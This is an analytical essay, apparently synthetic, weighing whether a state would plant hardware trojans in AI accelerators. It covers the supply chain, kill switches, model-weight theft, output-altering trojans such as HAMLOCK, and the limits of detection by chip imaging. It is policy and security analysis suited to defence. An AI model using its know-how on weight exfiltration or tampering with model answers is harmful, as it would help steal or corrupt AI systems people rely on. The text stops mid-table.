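# Would a State Plant Trojans in AI Chips at Scale? Weighing the Gains, the Risk of Discovery and the Deterrents

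## What a fleet-wide silicon trojan is and how its payoff can be weighed

A silicon trojan is a hidden, deliberate change to the circuits of a computer chip. The altered chip works normally until a particular condition, called the trigger, sets off the payload, an effect the chip's owner never agreed to. Engineers have studied the threat for about two decades, at first mostly in military electronics. In 2008 the security site OODA Loop described how a hostile state might ground aircraft with switches hidden in their avionics, and reported that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, was running a contest to find such circuits.

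The same question now arises for AI accelerators such as Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs, the chips on which companies train and run AI models. Few companies design advanced accelerators and even fewer manufacture them, so a state that could alter the silicon at the right point might place a hidden function in most of the world's AI computing. A state might still not want to, because the altered chips would probably sit in its own data centres too, someone might find the trojan before the state had any use for it, and the scandal could ruin the company that made the chips.

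### From the designer to the data centre

An accelerator's designer works out the chip's logic and arranges it as a layout, a file that describes every shape on every layer. Even at this first stage, designers depend on other firms for licensed, ready-made circuit blocks and specialised design software. Three vendors (Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens EDA) hold about 70 per cent of the market for that software, according to *A Survey of Chip-Based Hardware Backdoors* (Sahu, 2024).

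The layout then goes to a foundry, which manufactures the silicon. A commentary in Communications of the ACM attributes this division of labour to cost. A fabrication plant cost about $15 million in the mid-1970s and about $15 billion by 2016, and it is profitable only when it runs at full capacity, so one plant has to serve many designers. The largest foundry, the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), founded in 1987, made 12,682 different products for 534 customers in 2025, according to its annual report. Most of its plants are in Taiwan, but subsidiaries also have plants in Nanjing and Arizona.

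Next, a packager joins the finished silicon to stacks of memory on a substrate. TSMC also sells this step, so a single company can handle everything between the layout file and the packaged accelerator. The chips then go out to many buyers. NVIDIA's February 2026 annual report lists server manufacturers, system integrators and distributors among its direct customers, and they pass the equipment on to cloud companies, AI developers and governments.

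SEMI (2026), the chip industry's trade association, observes that no single company can see this chain from end to end. Some accelerators also end up in places their designers never intended. The Cipher Brief's *How China Built AI Dominance on Stolen American Silicon* describes a Houston businessman who pleaded guilty in October 2025 over a smuggling operation that moved processors to China and exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips.

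### Masks, triggers and payloads

To make a chip, the foundry first converts the layout into masks, which work as stencils. A lithography machine prints one mask's pattern onto a silicon wafer, the foundry etches or fills the exposed areas, and the process repeats with the next mask until the circuit is complete. A modern chip has over 100 layers, according to the commentary in Communications of the ACM.

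A foundry prints many wafers from the same set of masks, so a change to the layout data or to a mask recurs in the same place in every chip made from it, at almost no extra cost per chip. This makes a fleet-wide trojan possible, meaning one present in every chip of a product line, whoever buys it. A selective trojan is present only in chips meant for chosen buyers, so the attacker has to keep two versions of the product separate. Sahu nevertheless expects attackers to prefer selective use against valuable targets, because wide distribution raises the risk of exposure.

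Masks also limit the attack, because each new design needs new masks and the attacker must repeat the insertion. Nvidia, for example, launched its Blackwell design in 2024 and has since unveiled a successor, Rubin. One successful insertion would therefore cover a few years' output of one product line. The altered chips' share of the installed base, meaning all the accelerators in service at a given time, would rise as they replaced older chips and fall once a clean design took over. Owners cannot remove the trojan from chips still in service because, as Sahu points out, software updates and factory resets leave a hardware backdoor untouched.

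A trigger can be a particular pattern of input from outside the chip or an internal event, such as a clock reaching a certain date. It escapes detection mainly because it is rare, and testers cannot try every combination of inputs. An outside trigger has to reach machines behind a data centre's defences. A preset date avoids the need to send a message, but the attacker cannot then choose the moment or call the attack off.

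The payload might stop the chip, degrade it, leak data or falsify results. For AI hardware, *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) lists corrupting models, inserting backdoors into them and extracting information. *HAMLOCK* (2025) and *FINN-Tro* (2026) describe laboratory attacks of this sort on specialised or small accelerators, which are very different from data-centre GPUs.

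### The A2 demonstration and the public record

The best-known experiment with a foundry-stage trojan comes from the University of Michigan. In *A2*, Yang, Hicks and colleagues (2016) acted as a malicious foundry and had a working processor manufactured with a trojan inside. When triggered, the trojan gave an ordinary program the powers reserved for the operating system.

The trojan took up less than 0.08 per cent of a 2.1-square-millimetre chip. The team tested ten chips at six temperatures between −25 and 100 °C, and the attack succeeded on every chip at every temperature. They also ran five ordinary benchmark programs across the same range, and none of them triggered the trojan. The trojan's power use was far smaller than the normal fluctuations in the processor's power use. Communications of the ACM's *Are Computer Chips the New Security Threat?* adds that the team made 100 of the chips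 and gave some to government officials and industry executives.

These results show that a very small foundry-stage trojan can work reliably in real silicon and stay inactive under normal use. They apply only partly to AI accelerators, because the processor was a simple open-source design made on an already old manufacturing process, and the team didn't have to deceive a suspicious customer. Yang and colleagues thought a similar trojan in a large commercial processor would be harder to detect. But they expected the many duplicate units in such processors to make the trojan difficult to control, and an AI accelerator has thousands of duplicate units.

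Eurasia Review's *Threat Of Hardware Trojan Horses Is Bigger Than Thought* reports that a team at Tallinn University of Technology, imagining a single rogue engineer at a foundry with a few hours at most, needed just over one hour to add four trojans to a finished layout. That time covers only the editing, not the work of getting the altered file past colleagues, process controls and the customer's tests. Sahu reports a general view that the mask and wafer stage is the less feasible place to insert a backdoor, because the attacker needs access to so many processes.

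Outside the laboratory there are two much-cited cases, and both remain in dispute:

- Researchers at Cambridge found a hidden way into the ProASIC3, a reprogrammable chip with military and industrial uses. The function was in the silicon itself. Nobody has shown whether the manufacturer put it there on purpose or someone else in the supply chain did.
- In 2018 Bloomberg reported that Chinese spies had planted tiny chips on server circuit boards made by Supermicro. Apple, Amazon and Supermicro denied it, and later investigations did not support the story. Even if true, it would concern an extra part on a board and not a change to a chip's own circuits.

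As of October 2026, there is no known public confirmation of a foundry-inserted trojan in a commercial AI accelerator. SEMI's account of a talk by Daniel O'Loughlin of Qualcomm calls hardware trojans a tangible threat but cites no case. In 2022, John Hallman of Siemens EDA said in Semiconductor Engineering's *Chip Backdoors* that there were no publicly documented cases, and called this "the party line" of an industry more tight-lipped than the software business.

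People can reasonably disagree about how reassuring this silence is. Sahu offers four reasons for it: well-made backdoors are very hard to find, the risks deter attackers, an attacker can pass a backdoor off as an accidental flaw, and firms that find one prefer not to talk. Only the second implies that few attackers have tried, while the other three are compatible with trojans existing without the public knowing. We can't tell from the record which reasons are right, which is a good reason to examine the incentives directly.

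### Possible attackers

A state's route into the chip depends on which stage of the supply chain it can reach. In *Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain*, a white paper from the US standards institute NIST, Rekhi, Amberiadis and colleagues (2025) argue that a trojan can enter only before packaging: during design, during the integration of outside circuit blocks, or during manufacturing. Sahu would add the packager, which could swap in an altered piece of silicon. The white paper scores the threat at 10 when designer, integrator and manufacturer all collude, 8 without the manufacturer and 6 without the designer. These scores rank severity and are not measurements. Losing the designer lowers the score more because a designer knows the chip well enough to choose a very rare trigger, whereas a manufacturer has to add circuitry to someone else's layout, where a comparison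 may reveal it.

This ranking leaves out the foundry's advantage in reach. A foundry makes chips for competing designers, while a malicious designer can reach only its own products.

The United States could ask its chip designers to cooperate or legally compel them to. Nvidia and Google are both American companies, so this is the most direct route to the strongest position in the supply chain.

China has no such authority over the leading designers or over TSMC's plants in Taiwan. TSMC's plant in Nanjing is under Chinese jurisdiction but makes older kinds of chip. Beijing would have to coerce a company or its staff, or recruit insiders. A partial precedent for recruiting insiders is the case of Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer. US prosecutors charged him with stealing over 1,000 confidential files, some of them thought to cover TPU designs, while he secretly worked for two Chinese companies.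 He pleaded not guilty. Tampering with a production design would require much more of an insider than the alleged theft. Moving production to the United States would not remove the insider risk. Matthew Hicks, one of the A2 team, told Semiconductor Engineering that it is unrealistic to expect an onshore foundry to be free of spies.

Taiwan could act through its own industry, either with TSMC's cooperation or without its management's knowledge. Taiwan has the best physical access and perhaps the most to lose, since TSMC depends on competing customers and rival countries trusting it as a neutral supplier. Milos Prvulovic of Georgia Tech told Communications of the ACM that a semiconductor company caught with such a trojan would most likely go out of business.

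### The balance

An attacker's expected return can go into one line:

Net value = q(V − Bu − au·Lu) − d(Bd + ad·Ld) − C

The first bracket covers the consequences if the attacker uses the trojan successfully, and the second covers the consequences if someone finds it first. The suffix u means "after use" and the suffix d means "after discovery".

| Term | Meaning | What an estimate depends on |
|---|---|---|
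| q | Chance that the trojan works and the attacker uses it | Whether the trigger can reach guarded machines, and whether a crisis worth the attack arises before the chips retire |
| d | Chance that someone finds it first | How many people inspect the chips, with what methods, and for how many years |
| V | Gain from use | How much of a rival's computing the payload affects, and how soon the rival recovers |
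| Bu | Blowback after use: harm to the attacker's own users, firms or economy | How far the attacker and its allies run on the same chips |
| Bd | Blowback after discovery | What it would cost the attacker's own side to replace or distrust its chips |
| au | Chance of blame after use | Who had access, and who visibly profits from the timing |
| ad | Chance of blame after discovery | What the circuit reveals about the stage at which it entered |
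| Lu | Penalty if blamed after use | How victims would retaliate for damage already done |
| Ld | Penalty if blamed after discovery | Lost trade, sanctions and broken alliances, without any gain to set against them |
| C | Cost of implanting | How many people the attacker must recruit and silence, again for each chip generation |

The attacker cannot use a trojan that has already been discovered, so q and d together cannot exceed 1. The remaining probability, 1 − q − d, is the chance that the trojan fails unnoticed or that the chips are retired before anyone uses or finds it. In either case the attacker has spent C for nothing, unless having the trojan is valuable in itself.

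Rearranging the line gives the smallest gain that would justify the attack. The net value is positive only if

V > Bu + au·Lu + [d(Bd + ad·Ld) + C] / q

The division by q, the probability of use, matters most. The attacker may never use the trojan, and halving q doubles the weight of every downside of holding it. If discovery is twice as likely as use (an illustrative ratio), the loss from discovery counts double. Better inspection raises d, the probability of discovery, which also lowers the highest value q can take.

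These values depend on who the attacker is. The collapse of TSMC would be a national disaster for Taiwan, but Beijing and Washington would each judge the loss differently. Outsiders can estimate the terms only roughly, and they cannot calculate the balance until there is evidence on each one.

A positive result would not be enough, because the trojan must also beat cheaper means to the same end. Scripps News' *AI hardware can be hacked so chatbots provide dangerous answers, research shows* describes one that appeared in October 2026. The security firm Eclypsium changed a model's answers on an Nvidia platform in under a minute, without altered silicon. The attacker needed network access to an auxiliary processor in the data centre, and certain protections had to be off. Nvidia replied that strong memory protections can block the attack. Spies can also intercept equipment on its way to a buyer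 and add hardware to it.

Methods like these reach fewer machines, and a careful owner can often fix the weakness they exploit. But they take far less preparation, put no global supplier at risk, and let the attacker pick the victim. A state that wants to steal one company's model or spoil one training run has little reason to alter every accelerator on the market. The case for a fleet-wide trojan depends on the state needing to affect most of a rival's computing at once, or to reach machines that no intruder can reach by other means.

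## What the attacker would gain from a kill switch, stolen weights or sabotage

A fleet-wide trojan could disable a rival's chips, copy the AI models that run on them, or spoil the work they do. Each aim gives a different value for V, the attacker's gain from use, and requires something different of the chip. A state that attacks a rival's computing mostly wants time, either months the rival loses or months the attacker saves, so it makes sense to measure V in months rather than money where the evidence allows.

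### How long a kill switch would set a rival back

If the payload destroys the chip, the attacker's gain depends on how many chips are in service and how fast factories can replace them. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI, estimates both. Its *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts cumulative sales at about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* calculates a chip's H100-equivalents by dividing its peak rate of 8-bit arithmetic by that of Nvidia's H100, so one of Google's TPUv7 chips counts as about 2.3.

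Chips take time to install, so fewer were running than had been sold: an estimated 16 million or so H100-equivalents if installation lags sales by one quarter, and 12 million if it lags by two. All these figures are rough, because most of Epoch AI's uncertainty ranges span a factor of about two and the totals still include retired chips.

The base has grown a lot since then. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) reports that the capacity added each quarter has doubled roughly every nine months since 2024. If that pace held, cumulative sales passed 40 million H100-equivalents around the end of September 2026 (a derived figure). Google's added capacity grew at about the same pace. Voronoi's *Ranked* lists 976,000 H100-equivalents from Google in the last quarter of 2025, and Epoch AI's *AI chips* gives 2 million for the TPUs that Google's supplier Broadcom shipped in the third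 quarter of 2026.

The doubling time is enough to work out how long replacement would take. Let D be the time in which output doubles, and R today's output per month. If output has long grown at this steady rate, everything the factories have ever made adds up to

Installed base = R × D / ln 2

where ln 2 is about 0.693. A victim who loses the whole base and can buy chips only at today's rate, R, therefore needs D / ln 2 months to replace it. If output keeps growing at the same rate, the victim needs only D months, because under steady doubling each new period yields as much as all earlier periods together. With an illustrative D of 10 months, the two answers are 14.4 and 10 months. With Epoch's estimate of nine months, they are 13 and 9.

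A direct count gives nearly the same result. Voronoi's figures for the five largest designers add up to about 4.5 million H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2025. At that rate, replacing 20 million would take a little over 13 months.

Money would probably not be the bottleneck. Capacity tripled during 2025, so chips made that year provided about two-thirds of the total at year-end. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* estimates that the components for four leading designers' chips cost about $53 billion that year. Buyers pay far more than the component cost, but they were on course to spend nearly $1 trillion on AI chips and data centres in 2026.

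#### The wait for clean chips, and the chips that escape

Before the foundry could make replacement chips, engineers would have to work out what had happened and at which stage the change entered. The foundry would then need clean masks and would have to scrap the wafers it had already printed from the bad ones. Epoch AI assumes about 12 weeks between the use of a logic wafer and the sale of the finished chip. Installation would take additional time. The cloud company CoreWeave reported an installation time of about three months in May 2025 and had cut it to weeks by the end of that year.

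The delay might be six months, for example: two for diagnosis and masks, three for manufacturing and one for installation. If D is nine months, the whole setback would then be 15 to 19 months. It could be much longer if the tampering were in the design and the designer no longer trusted its files. IAPS's *How AI Chips Are Made* says that designing a cutting-edge AI chip takes a year or longer, although checking and repairing an existing design should take less time than starting again.

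Chips that escaped the attack would reduce this delay, starting with those outside the altered product line. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia chips provide over 66 per cent of the computing capacity in use, so even a trojan in every one of them would leave about a third of that capacity unaffected. Huawei's chips, about 6 per cent of those sold in 2025, come from a separate manufacturing chain. Some altered chips would also survive because they were still in boxes, or because an outside trigger could not reach them.

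If the attack destroys a fraction f of the base, replacing the lost chips takes f × D / ln 2 months at today's output, or D × log₂(1 + f) months if output keeps growing. The results in the table are all calculated from these formulas. They exclude any wait for clean chips and assume that victims can buy the same share of new chips as they held of the old ones.

| Loss | Months at today's output | Months if output keeps growing |
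|---|---|---|
| Whole base, D = 10 months (illustrative) | 14.4 | 10.0 |
| Whole base, D = 9 months (Epoch AI's estimate) | 13.0 | 9.0 |
| Two-thirds of the base, D = 9 months | 8.7 | 6.6 |
| One-third of the base, D = 9 months | 4.3 | 3.7 |

The wait for replacement chips would also be shorter after a partial attack than after a full one. Designers whose chips were clean could keep shipping from the first day, and TSMC could give them some of the wafers and packaging capacity that the affected designer no longer used.

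All these times are also upper estimates in one respect, because they assume the chips are permanently lost. A payload that only stops a chip is worth much less if engineers can find the cause and get the chip working again. The published experiments don't show that a small foundry-stage change could physically destroy a data-centre GPU, so an analyst should lower V for the chance that the damage is reversible.

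#### When a year's delay would matter

In peacetime, a rival that lost a year of AI computing would suffer a huge economic loss and then rebuild. The attacker would gain some relative advantage but would also enrage the rival. The shortfall would matter less over time. If output kept doubling every nine months once replacement began, then after nine months the victim would have half the computing it would otherwise have had, after 18 months three-quarters, and after 27 months seven-eighths.

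In a war, the fighting may be over before the replacements arrive. If armed forces rely on AI for intelligence, logistics or cyber defence, losing it for the first six months could lead to the loss of territory or ships that later chip deliveries won't bring back. A war over Taiwan could be worse, because TSMC makes nearly all leading AI chips and a blockade or bombardment might stop production at its plants there. R would then be close to zero until the plants restarted or other countries built new ones. The kill switch is therefore most valuable in a war over Taiwan, which is also the war that most worries observers of the chip industry.

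A close AI race is the other case in which months could be decisive. If one side is about to build systems that can do much of its AI research, a rival might value even a short delay, because the leader's advantage could otherwise compound. But the leading developers use a surprisingly small share of the world's computing. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together probably had fewer than 4 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. The industry sold more than that in that year's last quarter.

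This weakens the case for a kill switch as a weapon in the race. A government that gave these three developers priority could have re-equipped them with one quarter's output of clean chips. It might not even have needed new chips. If a third of the 16 million running H100-equivalents had survived, that would have been about 5 million, again more than the three developers used. Moving a training run to another designer's chips takes considerable software work, and the owners of the surviving chips would be reluctant to give them up, but a government that believed its future depended on the race could insist. The same reasoning applies to armed forces, whose most urgent work probably needs a small share of the total.

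The value of a kill switch therefore rises steeply as the share of chips it can disable approaches 100 per cent. Destroying two-thirds of the chips would wreck many businesses but still leave enough for a state's highest priorities. To disable the remaining chips too, the attacker would need trojans in several designers' products and across several generations. Epoch expects the largest developers to take a growing share of the world's computing power over the next few years, which would leave less spare capacity and raise V.

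V also depends on who attacks. Epoch AI finds that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 per cent of AI computing at the end of 2025. Of the AI computing sold since 2022, it places about 72 per cent in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including chips that China makes itself. A switch that disabled everything would give Beijing a large relative gain. If Washington used the same switch, it would disable roughly seven units of computing in the United States for each unit in China. If Taiwan used it, it would do the most damage to the country it most relies on for protection.

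### Stolen weights and the way out of the building

A trained AI model consists of a very large set of numbers called weights, or parameters. Anyone with a copy of them can run the model without paying for the research and training behind it. An accelerator has to load the weights to run the model, so a trojan inside it could in principle read them.

Reading the weights is easier than getting a copy out of the data centre. An accelerator doesn't normally have its own external network connection. Its traffic passes through host computers, network cards, switches and gateways that the owner controls and can monitor, and altering the accelerator chip does not give the attacker control of those machines. A large model is also spread over many chips. A one-terabyte model would fill at least 13 H100s with 80 gigabytes of memory each, so the attacker would have to collect part of the model from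 each chip and reassemble it.

One terabyte is a reasonable size to use as an example. Leading American developers generally don't publish the size of their models, but the Chinese company Moonshot AI released an open model called Kimi K2 in 2025 with about a trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter, that makes a terabyte. The time needed to send it depends entirely on the connection (all derived figures):

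- At 10 gigabits per second, an ordinary speed inside a data centre, the transfer takes about 13 minutes.
- At 1 megabit per second, it takes about three months.
- At 1 kilobit per second, it takes about 250 years.

Defenders can exploit the size of a model's weights by limiting how fast data can leave. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a study by Nevo, Lahav and colleagues for the research institute RAND, lists 38 distinct ways to attack a model's confidentiality and sets out five levels of security against increasingly capable thieves. To stop the most capable states, it proposes measures that include physical limits on the bandwidth between the machines that hold the weights and the outside world. When Anthropic activated its AI Safety Level 3 protections in May 2025, it said it had begun to limit outbound traffic from the environments that hold its weights. It argued that a model's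 size then helps the defender, who has more time to notice a theft in progress.

Such limits suit a training cluster, which doesn't need to send out much data. They are harder to apply where a model serves the public, because its answers have to be sent to users. A hypothetical site that produces a billion tokens (pieces of words) a day sends out about four gigabytes of text, so it would take 250 days to send as much data as a one-terabyte model contains. Another that produces a trillion tokens a day would take only six hours, so a cap on volume alone can't protect a very busy service.

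Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, studied thieves who hide weights inside ordinary answers. Their defence recomputes a model's answers on a trusted machine and checks whether the differences are larger than normal variation would explain. On a model with 30 billion parameters, the check cut the information a thief could smuggle out to less than 0.5 per cent, which slows the theft more than 200-fold. Stealing the weights from the trillion-token site would then take at least 50 days instead of six hours. Even this assumes the thief receives every answer, but in practice most go to other customers.

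A chip trojan therefore solves only one part of the theft, which may not be the hardest. The attacker still needs a hidden way to send the weights out, and someone who controls that route may be able to reach the stored weights without a trojan. Most of the methods on RAND's list don't require tampering with accelerators. They include bribing employees, breaking into networks and exploiting flaws in the software around the model.

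A thief also has little need for a trojan in every chip, because one copy of the weights is enough. Putting it in every chip does offer some insurance, since a state planning years ahead can't know which company will lead or where that company will keep its best model. But the state would then be putting the trojan in millions of chips that will never hold anything worth stealing.

Stolen weights are also of limited value. A stolen model saves the thief at most the time it would have needed to build an equally good one. If the thief's own best model is six months behind (an illustrative gap), V is about six months, and it shrinks when the victim releases a better model. Epoch AI describes open models such as DeepSeek's, which anyone can download, as not too far behind the leaders in quality. The thief also needs enough chips to run the stolen model, and this is a tighter constraint for China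 than for the United States. Stolen weights would be worth far more if the victim had kept back a model much better than anything public, for instance one that could speed up the thief's own AI research.

### Crashes, wrong arithmetic and altered answers

Sabotage is subtler than a kill switch because the victim keeps using the chips. A trojan could make a machine crash more often or miscalculate without warning, or it could make a model give answers the attacker has chosen. These differ greatly in how much harm they could do before someone became suspicious.

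#### Crashes that could pass for ordinary faults

Large training runs often break down even when nobody interferes. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 466 interruptions during 54 days of training on up to 16,384 H100s. Of these, 419 were unexpected, about one every three hours. Meta traced roughly 78 per cent of the unexpected interruptions to confirmed or suspected hardware faults. But the team saved the model's state regularly and automated most of the recovery, so the run still spent over 90 per cent of its time on useful training.

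Later records show the same combination of frequent faults and small losses. In *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (2024), Kokolis and colleagues, also at Meta, used 11 months of data from two research clusters to project that a job on 16,384 GPUs would fail every 1.8 hours on average, and one on 131,072 GPUs about every 14 minutes. In 2025 ByteDance reported a three-month run on 9,600 GPUs that was productive 97 per cent of the time. Google wrote in its technical report on Gemini 2.5, from the same year, that TPU computation took up 93.4 per cent of the training run's time.

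This background noise gives a saboteur some cover, but the Llama 3 figures suggest that sabotage small enough to hide in it would do little damage. The run lost less than 130 hours to 466 stops, an average of under 17 minutes each. Suppose that a trojan raised the number of unexpected stops by 20 per cent, an illustrative figure that a busy team might put down to a bad batch of chips. At that average, the 84 extra stops would take up less than 24 hours of the 54-day run, or under 2 per cent. With computing capacity doubling every nine months, normal growth would make up for a loss of that size in about a week.

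Doubling the number of stops would lose the operator at most five days in 54, and it would be very hard to overlook. Operators record which chips fail and why, so that they can replace the bad ones and complain to the supplier. A saboteur who caused enough crashes to matter would therefore risk an inspection that could expose the trojan.

#### Arithmetic that goes wrong silently

A chip can also return a wrong number without reporting an error. Engineers call this silent data corruption, and it happens naturally in chips with small defects. Meta attributed only six of its 419 unexpected stops to this corruption, but its log would not include cases that nobody noticed.

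Google looked for such errors more actively. According to the Gemini 2.5 report, Google's system repeated about 0.25 per cent of training steps after detecting possible corruption, and about 6 per cent of those repeats involved a real hardware fault. That is roughly one training step in 6,700. Repeating the suspicious steps took very little extra computing.

The effect on the model is harder to judge. In *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025) compared machines that had failed production tests with healthy machines doing the same calculations. Most of the errors disturbed the calculations only slightly, but they could add up over time. Some models drifted towards different final weights, and in some cases the training loss, which measures how far off the model's predictions are, suddenly jumped.

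Sabotage that changes a model's weights doesn't necessarily make the model worse, since two honest training runs also end with different weights. Training tolerates small random errors well, and large ones show up in the loss, which engineers watch closely. Errors in between might waste weeks of work before anyone found the cause. The natural faults in these records don't show how much harm a deliberate pattern of errors could do, because an attacker would choose errors that defects would rarely produce. The evidence supports a low V for random corruption, but V for designed corruption remains unknown.

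#### Answers that the attacker chooses

An attacker could gain more from altering a model's answers than from delaying the victim's work. A model that wrote insecure code for a ministry, or missed a certain kind of ship in satellite images, could help the attacker for as long as people trusted it. Researchers have shown this on a small scale with trojans in accelerators.

In *Evil from Within* (2023), Warnecke, Speith and colleagues added a trojan to a commercial accelerator design from Xilinx, a maker of reprogrammable chips, and tested it on a model that recognises traffic signs. Once armed, the trojan replaced a few of the model's parameters while the chip was using them, so that the model classified a stop sign with a certain visual pattern as a right-of-way sign. The stored copy of the model stayed intact, so checks on that copy would find nothing wrong.

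The attack changed 30 parameters, or 0.069 per cent of the model, and the visual pattern covered 6.25 per cent of the image. The trojan made the accelerator's circuit 0.24 per cent larger without slowing it down. Altered hardware can therefore corrupt an answer even when the software and the stored model are both clean.

Warnecke and colleagues also show how much work remains for the attacker after delivery. Nobody knows at the time of manufacture which models a chip will run, so their attacker later obtains the model, calculates the harmful changes and loads them into the trojan in the field. For a car, they suggest this might happen during a routine inspection or through a break-in. They consider the whole attack within reach of states and multinational companies. They note that an attacker might put the trojan in every vehicle and arm it only in selected ones.

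That second visit would be very difficult in a data centre. The attacker would have to steal a copy of the model's weights, with all the difficulties that involves, and then find a way to send instructions back in. Someone with that much access could often tamper with the software instead.

*HAMLOCK* splits the attack between the chip and the model. The attacker makes small changes to the model so that it produces a distinctive internal signal when a trigger appears in an image, and a trojan in the accelerator detects the signal and changes the final answer. The changed model looks harmless on its own because the other half of the attack is in the chip. In tests on standard image collections, from handwritten digits to the photographs of ImageNet, the attack succeeded nearly every time and barely reduced the model's normal accuracy. The trojan added as little as 0.01 per cent to the chip's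 area and power use. But the attacker needs access to both the chip and the model, and the companies with the most valuable models train them themselves.

Both experiments were far from the conditions in a modern AI data centre. The traffic-sign model had about 43,000 parameters (30 were 0.069 per cent of the total), so a trillion-parameter model is more than 20 million times larger. An image classifier chooses from a fixed list of labels, whereas a language model writes its answer one token at a time, so a useful lie has to stay coherent over many tokens. Developers also spread a large model over many GPUs and replace it every few months, after which the attacker would have to start again. It isn't clear how many parameters an attacker would have to change in a large language model, and the number may not grow in proportion to the model's size. Until someone demonstrates the attack on such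 a model running on data-centre GPUs, these results are evidence that it could work in principle but are of little use for estimating V.

### Doctored technology in the Farewell case

During the Cold War, the United States passed sabotaged technology to the Soviet Union. Gus Weiss, who worked on the US National Security Council staff and helped devise the plan, described it in *The Farewell Dossier: Duping the Soviets* (1996), published in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*.

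The Soviet Union ran a large programme to acquire Western technology, partly by theft and partly through front companies. Vladimir Vetrov, a KGB officer who evaluated what the programme collected, volunteered to spy for French intelligence, which code-named him Farewell, and supplied about 4,000 documents. President Mitterrand told President Reagan about him in July 1981, and the Americans learned from the documents what the Soviets had already obtained and what they still wanted.

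Weiss writes that he met the CIA's director, William Casey, in January 1982 and suggested using this shopping list. The United States would let the Soviets acquire the items on it, but altered to work at first and fail later. Casey liked the idea, and American companies helped to prepare the goods. According to Weiss, doctored chips ended up in Soviet military equipment, flawed turbines went into a gas pipeline, and defective plans disrupted chemical plants and a tractor factory.

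The most famous part of the story came later and is the least certain. In his memoir *At the Abyss* (2004), Thomas Reed, a former Air Force secretary who had also served on Reagan's National Security Council staff, wrote that sabotaged control software caused an enormous explosion on a Siberian gas pipeline in 1982. Weiss's article mentions flawed turbines but no explosion. Vasily Pchelintsev, who had headed the KGB in the Tyumen region, said in 2004 that the only such explosion that year resulted from poor construction and that workers repaired the damage within a day. The political scientist Thomas Rid, in *Cyber War Will Not Take Place* (2013), also found the evidence thin and noted the lack of reports from the time. An analyst should therefore leave the explosion out of any estimate of V.

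The rest of Weiss's account is more plausible, although he was describing the success of his own idea and gave no measure of the total damage. The columnist William Safire, a friend of Weiss, argued in 2004 that once the Soviets realised what had happened, they had to suspect everything else they had stolen. Sabotage of this kind can slow a rival by forcing it to recheck equipment that works, regardless of how many machines fail.

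The Farewell operation is a precedent for selective sabotage, but its circumstances were unusually favourable. The doctored goods went to buyers who had no right to them and could hardly complain to the manufacturer. The Americans knew what those buyers wanted, didn't have to use the same faulty parts in their own systems, and didn't endanger the reputation of a supplier their allies depended on.

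The closest modern equivalent is the trade in smuggled AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The median estimate is 660,000, roughly a third of the country's AI computing. An American agency that wanted to repeat the Farewell operation could try to slip doctored equipment into that trade without altering any chips sold to lawful customers.

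## How likely the trojan is to be found across millions of chips

A state that plants a trojan for a future crisis may have to keep it secret for years. The discovery rate is the chance per year that someone finds the trojan while it is still unused. The rate depends on who looks, whether their methods can detect the trojan, and how many people already know about it.

### One secret in every copy

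A fleet-wide trojan is the same in every copy of a chip, so anyone who finds it in one has found it in the whole product line. A laboratory that published the location of a real foundry trojan could expect others to confirm it by buying another chip and looking in the same place. Bloomberg's Supermicro story was never confirmed this way, because nobody publicly produced a board with the extra part on it.

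A simple formula gives the chance that sampling finds at least one altered chip:

Chance of discovery = 1 − (1 − f·s)^k

If a share f of chips is infected, and inspecting an infected chip reveals the trojan with probability s, then inspecting a randomly chosen chip reveals it with probability f·s. The chance that k such inspections all find nothing is (1 − f·s)^k.

Suppose that inspecting an infected chip has a 50 per cent chance of revealing the trojan, and that inspectors examine five chips (both figures are illustrative). If every chip is infected, they have a 97 per cent chance of finding the trojan. If only one chip in a thousand is infected, the chance falls to about 0.25 per cent, and they would need to inspect about 6,900 chips to raise it to 97 per cent. A selective trojan is therefore very hard to find by sampling the whole market. But a targeted buyer may do much better by sampling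 its own deliveries, because nearly all of those chips could be infected.

The most detailed inspections destroy the chip, so a buyer can use them only on a sample. *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* (2024) suggests combining these inspections with a cut-and-choose protocol, in which the buyer randomly picks which chips to inspect and relies on the results for the rest.

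#### When more inspections add nothing

The formula assumes that each inspection has an independent chance of finding the trojan. That is reasonable when inspections fail for random reasons, such as a scratch on one sample. It is wrong if the method cannot detect the change at that chip generation, because s is then zero for every copy and more inspections do not help.

Usually nobody knows in advance whether a method can see a particular change. Let m be the chance that it can:

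Chance of discovery = m × [1 − (1 − f·s)^k]

With m = 0.5, and with f = 1 and s = 0.5 as before, five inspections have a 48 per cent chance of success and five thousand have a 50 per cent chance. After the first few chips, using a better microscope or a different method raises that chance far more than inspecting another chip.

### What a microscope can see

*Red Team vs. Blue Team* (Puschner, Moos and colleagues, 2023) is the best public test of imaging. It used real chips from four generations, which Moos had designed and sent out for manufacture at 90, 65, 40 and 28 nanometres. A smaller number means a newer process with finer features. The researchers couldn't alter the finished silicon, so a red team changed the design files instead, which creates the same kind of mismatch between a file and a chip. A blue team then searched for the mismatches without knowing what or where they were.

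The logic in these chips consists of standard cells, which are small ready-made circuits that each do a simple job. The red team made ten changes to each chip. Four added logic cells where there should have been only filler, and six replaced one logic cell with another. In total, there were 40 changes among 3.4 million cells. The blue team removed silicon from the back of each chip until it reached the layer containing the cells, photographed that layer with an electron microscope, and used software to compare every cell with the design.

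| Generation | Added cells found | Replaced cells found | False alarms | Hours of imaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 136 | 34 |
| 65 nm | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 6 | 23 |
| 40 nm | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 15 | 53 |
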